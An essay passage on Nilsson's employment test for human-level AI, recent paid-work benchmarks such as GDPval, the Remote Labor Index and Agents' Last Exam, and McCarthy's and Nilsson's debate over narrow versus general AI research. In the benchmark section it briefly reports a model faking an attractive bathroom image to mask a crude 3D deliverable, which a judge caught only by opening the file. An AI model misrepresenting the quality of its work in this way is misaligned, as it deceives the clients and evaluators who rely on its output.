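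If testers keep updating the list, the score can fall as machines improve. Suppose machines can do 11 of the 22 jobs, employers automate all 11, and someone makes a new list of the jobs that people still do. The score drops from 50% to zero. Because Nilsson counted the jobs machines can do, a tester can avoid this drop by keeping the old list. But over time, more of the old list will be work that nobody does any more, and it will leave out new jobs.

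Nilsson also left "acceptably" undefined. Muehlhauser suggested using vocational exams, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. That would work for some jobs, but it is hard to think of an exam that would show whether a machine was an acceptable marriage counselor.

Some people object to a much easier test than the one Nilsson proposed. Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* has described the employment test as requiring a machine to do *an* economically important job at least as well as humans. Nilsson's test covers the jobs humans do, and each one adds only 1/*N* to the score. Machines passed the one-job version long ago. In the 1940s a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing said in 1947 that the ACE, an electronic computer he had designed, could do any job a human computer could in one ten-thousandth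 of the time.

### Comparison with HLMI and AGI

Several later definitions of advanced AI also refer to human work. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* quotes two definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term used in expert surveys, and the definition of AGI in OpenAI's 2018 charter. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote one HLMI definition for a 2014 survey, and Katja Grace and colleagues wrote the other for a 2016 survey.

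| | How much work? | How well? | Must it be cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test (2005) | A fraction of all jobs | Acceptably | No |
| HLMI (2014) | Most professions | At least as well as a typical human | No |
| HLMI (2016) | Every task | Better than human workers | Yes |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | No |

A program without a body that did all 13 of the non-manual jobs as well as a typical worker would score 59% on Nilsson's test, but on this list it would qualify as HLMI in the 2014 sense because it could do most of the 22 jobs. A machine that did every job as well as a mediocre but acceptable employee would score 100% on Nilsson's test, but it wouldn't be AGI by OpenAI's definition because it wouldn't outperform people. A robot dishwasher that costs ten times a dishwasher's wage would count toward Nilsson's score but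 wouldn't meet the 2016 definition of HLMI.

### Benchmarks of paid work

Nobody seems to have run Nilsson's test on his own list, but several groups have built something close to parts of it. Sanctuary AI, a Canadian robotics company, has used O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, to analyse the work it wants its general-purpose robots to do. But most of the published scores are for work on a computer.

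OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations. *ShellBench* (2026) explains that experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. *Work Agents* (2026) lists two scores for GDPval, the share of comparisons the model wins and the share it wins or ties. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.4 won or tied 83% of comparisons.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is much harder. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a human about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the test. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in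 *Remote Labor Index* that October, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a top score of 16.1% in July. Scores rose rapidly over nine months, but the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, so it was not always much cheaper than the freelancer.

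The RLI results also depend heavily on the meaning of "acceptably". The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about earlier models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice that the model it delivered was crude and misshapen.

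*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, comes closest to Nilsson's method because its designers started from the government's list of occupations. They grouped occupations that use similar software into 55 subfields, leaving out industries whose main work isn't digital. Experts contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. Software checks most results against a hidden reference, which avoids the problem of unreliable judges but limits the benchmark to work with checkable results. In the first results, the best model completed 24% of tasks, according to The College Fix's *'Far from human level'*, and the average pass rate on the hardest tier was below 1%.

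By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, completing 45.9% of the 122 public tasks. Moonshot's Kimi 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each completed 43.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6%. The designers had changed the set of tasks since the summer, but that probably doesn't explain the rise, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3% on the new version and Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) had reported 30.6% for it on the earlier one. With partial credit, Gemini's score was 77.4%, but an employer may have little use for partly finished work.

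These tests cover only a small part of Nilsson's list. By a rough count, GDPval includes jobs closely related to five of the 22, or 23%: programmer, proofreader, paralegal, financial examiner, and procurement and sales engineer. *Agents' Last Exam* clearly covers three, or 14%, with tasks such as extracting data from company accounts, calculating legal fees and finding the fault in a payment system. The RLI covers only programming, or 5%, because most of its projects are in design and media, which Nilsson's sample happens to leave out.

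The tests provide very little evidence about the seven jobs that mainly involve dealing with people. GDPval includes some such occupations, but the experts judge the documents and files these workers produce, not how they treat customers. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) recommends that designers include more interaction with other people and more management and legal work. Only two of the 122 tasks in the new version of *Agents' Last Exam* involve legal work.

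The best evidence on the nine manual jobs is Anthropic's study of robots, which found that they can do much of the work in warehouses but little in nursing or general repair, even in highly controlled settings. So the hand packer's job is probably closer to automation than the home health aide's or the small engine repairer's.

Even a perfect score on one of these benchmarks wouldn't show that a machine could do the corresponding jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the RLI and a third benchmark in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and found the tasks too well defined and self-contained to show this. Someone has already written the brief and chosen the files, which removes much of what McCarthy called the common sense informatic situation. A lodging manager, for example, has to notice that something needs doing before anyone writes a brief.

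In one respect, though, the scores are more encouraging for Nilsson's programme than they look. The leading models are general, so the same model may attempt accounting, animation and brain imaging. They are much closer to his educable system than to 22 separate programs, though they start with far more built-in knowledge than the child-like system he had in mind.

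## The complaint that AI drifted into narrow applications

For most of McCarthy's and Nilsson's careers, few of their colleagues were trying to build a general machine, and both men complained about it for decades. Their complaint has four parts:

1. The founders of AI set out to build human-level AI.
2. From the 1970s, money and effort moved to programs for particular applications.
3. That kind of work does not lead to human-level AI.
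4. Researchers and funders should therefore put more into basic research.

McCarthy believed all of this. Nilsson agreed that the field had changed direction, but he expected a general program to make good use of the specialised ones.

### McCarthy's case

Before McCarthy succeeded Nilsson as president of AAAI in 1983, he kept a file of notes called *To do as president* (1983). He wanted members to work on the fundamental problems of AI and spend less time on demos and debugging tools. He thought sponsors were distorting the field, but that this was "really more our fault than theirs". Two members, by contrast, wanted a more "professional" organisation, because their clients had found the 1982 conference unhelpful.

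As president, McCarthy complained in a 1983 message to members that there was too little basic research. In his next message, *We Need Better Standards for AI Research*, he said one reason was that researchers found it hard to tell whether a piece of work had made basic progress. Many papers reported only that a computer had done something no computer had done before. McCarthy called this the "Look, ma, no hands" syndrome. Often the author had tried the program on only one problem, and readers could suspect that he had tuned it to that problem.

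McCarthy preferred work that identified a mechanism and showed that a whole class of problems needed it. His example was alpha-beta, a rule for game-playing programs. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it stops looking at other replies to that move. People do this too, but the first chess programmers had not noticed. Without alpha-beta, the number of positions a program has to examine is sometimes squared, for example from a thousand to a million.

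In September 1984 McCarthy drafted an announcement, *Basic research in AI committee*, about a funding cut. Congress had just removed $21 million for basic AI research from the budget of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. As McCarthy understood it, the reasoning was that AI had become a usable technology, so the National Science Foundation (NSF) could take over the basic research. He thought NSF was very unlikely to find the money. He also said that NSF's AI grants had favoured applications since the early 1970s, when the slogan was "Research Applied to National Needs".

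McCarthy thought something similar had happened in the early 1970s, when researchers left promising lines of work for "practical projects" that were supposed to produce results in two or three years. Many of them "bootlegged" some basic research on the side. A decade later, he wrote, people had mostly forgotten the practical projects, while the bootlegged research was better known and had contributed more to the applications of the day. If he was right, even a funder who cares only about applications should pay for basic research. But his account is fairly weak evidence, because he named no examples of either kind and was drafting an appeal for support.

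In his 1998 lecture abstract, McCarthy complained that many people had redefined AI, which he blamed on slow progress and the demand to exploit existing discoveries. Some of their definitions left humans to do parts of the task that a human-level program should do itself. Amarel's three-digit version of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle is an example. McCarthy thought such definitions especially harmed students. In 2004 he doubted that much of the research aimed at short-term payoff was on any path to human-level AI, and added that the researchers didn't claim it was. A year later he addressed a manifesto on the future of AI to DARPA and NSF, the two agencies he had worried about in 1984.

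McCarthy did not object to narrow problems as such, but he wanted researchers to choose domains that reveal a lot about how intelligence works. He called these domains "Drosophilas", after the fruit flies that geneticists study. In his presidential notes, he distinguished chess as a drosophila from chess as a sport.

*The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) describes two checkers programs that show the difference. In the early 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM began a program that learned from its own wins and losses, and he hoped to find out something about learning itself. Chinook, which a Canadian group began in 1989, played at world-champion level by searching at least 19 moves ahead and looking up endings in a database of all 443,748,401,247 positions with eight or fewer pieces. Chinook played much better, but Samuel's program was closer to what McCarthy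 wanted from research.

### Nilsson's case

In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson described a major shift from general-purpose programs to what he called performance programs, which are competent only in one area of expertise. But he also thought the field was starting to move back towards general competence. The new general programs would use performance programs as tools, much as people do. Nilsson (2010) later recalled calling such systems "habile". For example, a habile program in a hospital could use a performance program to diagnose blood infections. It would not need that expertise itself, but it would have to determine when to run the performance program, what information to supply and what to do with the result.

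The two men therefore wanted different remedies. McCarthy wanted researchers to discover the missing concepts, and he was in no hurry to assemble them into a product. Nilsson wanted researchers to build whole systems in addition to their work on specialised programs, which he did not consider a dead end.

In his 2008 lecture, Nilsson listed 22 technical tools that AI research had produced and noted that people were using them in fields from genomics to aeronautics. But little work was being done toward human-level AI, and he asked his audience why.

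Nilsson ended with a chart from Peter Hart, who had worked with him on Shakey. It plots AI's progress by the age of the person a machine can match, and it shows machines matching some adult specialists decades before they can match a child. A 40-year-old diagnostician comes first, around 1970, followed by a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005, the year a robot car from Stanford won DARPA's desert race. A 10-year-old comes last, at a date marked "??".

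Nilsson's experience suggests part of the answer to his question. When he proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors sometimes asked, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?" He replied that it was general-purpose, which seldom satisfied sponsors who had a specific problem to solve.

Other researchers made similar complaints. Minsky told an interviewer in the 1990s that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Douglas Lenat, who started CYC, gave a talk in 2006 called "Whatever Happened to AI?", in which he listed ten things that had held the field back.

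### Did the field change direction?

McCarthy said in 2004 that all the early AI researchers aimed for human-level AI. The early record is too mixed to support "all", as the modest plans in the Dartmouth proposal show. "Drift" is therefore a slightly misleading word, but this barely weakens the recommendation, because researchers may have neglected an important goal even if they never agreed on one.

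It is easier to establish that the field moved toward applications, although McCarthy and Nilsson gave no figures for how it divided its money. By the mid-1990s, companies were using thousands of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Most successful AI projects were narrow in scope, with a single objective and a stable setting. The Stanford team behind STAIR, a robot meant to do many household and office jobs, contrasted its work with a "30-year trend of working on fragmented AI subfields".

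However, funders still supported some work on general systems. In the 2000s, DARPA paid for a programme called Personalized Assistant that Learns, which Nilsson describes in his history. DARPA wanted assistants that could reason, learn from experience, take advice, explain themselves and cope with surprises, which resembles McCarthy's own list. More than thirty universities and companies took part in CALO, one of the programme's main projects. DARPA was already paying for some of what McCarthy wanted when he wrote his manifesto, though it asked for software to help with military decisions.

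### Does applied work lead to general AI?

The simplest defence of applied work is that a field supported by public money should be able to show steady progress, as AI could. The US Department of Defense concluded that one program for scheduling flights in the Gulf War had more than repaid everything it had spent on AI. Researchers also tended to undersell their successes. *AI growing up* points out that after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, many of them insisted that the program had no intelligence and was not AI.

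McCarthy could have accepted all of this, since a program can be useful without bringing human-level AI any closer. A better defence of applied work is that it produces general methods. In the National Research Council's *Achieving Intelligence* (2004), Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University described a common pattern in computer science, in which researchers write a program for a new application and then look for a general principle and the class of problems it covers.

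TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM, is a good example. It used a small neural network to estimate each player's chance of winning from a position. After each move, it adjusted the network to bring its estimate for the previous position closer to its estimate for the new one. If it rated white's chances at 60% before a move and 70% after it, it would raise the first estimate a little. Each game ended with a known result, and over millions of games against itself, these results improved its estimates for earlier and earlier positions. TD-Gammon became one of the best players in the world. Tesauro had to describe the board to the network, but the learning rule isn't specific to backgammon, and researchers have used similar methods to schedule work and control robots.

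Expert systems fit McCarthy's complaint much better. Developers rarely managed to reuse one system's knowledge in another, and they could not easily combine a vision program with a speech program someone else wrote. To make a system more useful, they usually had to tailor it more closely to its setting.

Machine translation is the most important counterexample to McCarthy's view. Early programs looked up words in a dictionary, and later ones analysed phrases and sentences. Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM tried a method that looked much cruder, based on statistical ideas they had already applied to speech recognition. They ignored grammar and definitions, and counted which words tended to appear together in matching French and English sentences.

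A program of this kind also needs to put the English words in a likely order. In a simple version, it estimates the probability of each word from the two before it:

P(*water* | *fears cold*) = count(*fears cold water*) / count(*fears cold*)

If "fears cold" occurs 50 times in a large collection of English text, and "water" follows it 20 times, the estimated probability that "water" comes next is 40%. By 2012 Google's statistical translator could turn the French proverb *Chat échaudé craint l'eau froide* into "A scalded cat fears cold water". American Scientist called the success of such "shallow" methods both exciting and perplexing, because they "weren't supposed to work".

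Today's language models also learn to predict the next word, but they use a neural network instead of a table of counts and can take account of many thousands of earlier words instead of two. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation. Much of the technology behind the most general AI systems yet built therefore came from speech recognition and translation, which companies wanted for practical reasons. McCarthy was wrong to doubt that such work could be a step toward human-level AI.

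### Is human-level AI a good goal?

Some critics thought researchers were right to abandon human-level AI as a goal. Patrick Hayes, who had described the frame problem with McCarthy, and Ken Ford argued that the goal was in some ways too modest, because programs already outperformed people in many areas. They added that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds, and that "human cognition is not in short supply".

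The comparison with birds does not count against McCarthy, who never required machines to work as people do. Nilsson replied to the rest of the argument by saying that many human skills remained to be automated and that researchers would keep trying for two reasons. Employers would want machines that were cheaper than workers, and scientists would want to understand the brain by building models of it. These reasons support a good prediction that people will pursue human-level AI, but they don't show that people should.

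Brynjolfsson objects that the first of those incentives is already too strong. Workers lose bargaining power when a machine replaces them, and the gains go to the machine's owner, whereas workers who use a machine to do something new remain necessary and can share in the gains. He also thinks imitation greatly limits what machines can achieve, since automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks plenty of leisure and pottery but no vaccines.

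One reply is that a machine with general abilities could do new things, such as inventing vaccines, as well as old ones. This answers the point about the ceiling but not the one about bargaining power, because a machine that can do every job can also do the new jobs. Nilsson's employment test makes this especially clear, since a perfect score means employers could do without human workers.

In a 2025 position paper, *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued instead that researchers should pursue many specific goals. They said the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things, and that appealing to generality lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for and how to test it. Nilsson's sponsors had made much the same point when they asked what his robot would do.

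This objection applies less to McCarthy and Nilsson than to many people who now talk about AGI. Their criteria, elaboration tolerance and the fraction of jobs a machine can do, are fairly specific, and researchers can work on them without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. But the paper is right that a broad goal does not tell anyone what to do next. McCarthy himself worked mostly on logic, which has contributed little to the systems that have come closest to his goal.

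### How the goal came back

Large companies now pursue general AI openly. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 to build it, and OpenAI's founders adopted a similar aim in 2015. In October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. The following month, Legg provisionally estimated a 65% chance that what he calls "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028.

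This deliberate pursuit mattered because a translation company had little reason to train a network on all kinds of text and then see what else it could do. OpenAI had such a reason, and its researchers reported in 2020 that GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic when given a few examples in its prompt, without separate training for each task. That result gave OpenAI a reason to spend far more on a single general model.

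DeepMind and OpenAI wanted to build a general machine, but they did not start out knowing how. DeepMind put much of its early effort into programs that learned to play games, and OpenAI worked on games and a robot hand before it focused mainly on language models. Both labs' later success depended on methods that others had developed for narrower purposes.

It also depended on basic research of the kind McCarthy wanted funders to protect. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks in the 2000s, when most of the field had lost interest, with support from a small Canadian research programme. McCarthy would probably not have chosen their subject, but in his presidential notes he planned to tell members which problems he thought were fundamental, and to urge anyone who disagreed to decide for themselves which problems were fundamental and work on those.

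Some companies were already applying AI, and McCarthy's 1984 committee originally meant to persuade them to start basic research, mostly in their own laboratories. Companies now do a great deal of basic research, but they have not followed McCarthy's plan of discovering the concepts first. They sell each generation of models while they work on the next.

### Nilsson's forecast about tools

Nilsson's 1995 forecast has held up well. A modern AI agent is a language model that can operate other software. A developer gives the model a written description of each tool and its inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a set format, and other software carries it out and returns the result as text. If someone asks for the best move in a chess position, the agent can send the position to a chess engine, which is a performance program in Nilsson's sense, and report the answer.

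He thought the transition was already beginning in 1995, but such agents became common only in the 2020s. He also expected the general program to rely on specialized programs more than it does. Translation needed its own programs in 1995, but a language model can now translate without calling any other software. Many of the tools agents use most, such as web search and programs that run code, were built for ordinary users or programmers and are not expert systems.

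Nilsson wanted general programs to find out which tools were available and learn to use them. Current agents can often use an unfamiliar tool after reading its description, which is a large part of what he asked for. They are worse at improving with practice. A new employee who struggles with accounting software on Monday will usually be quicker by Friday, but an agent may start from the same description every time unless someone saves its notes or trains the model further.
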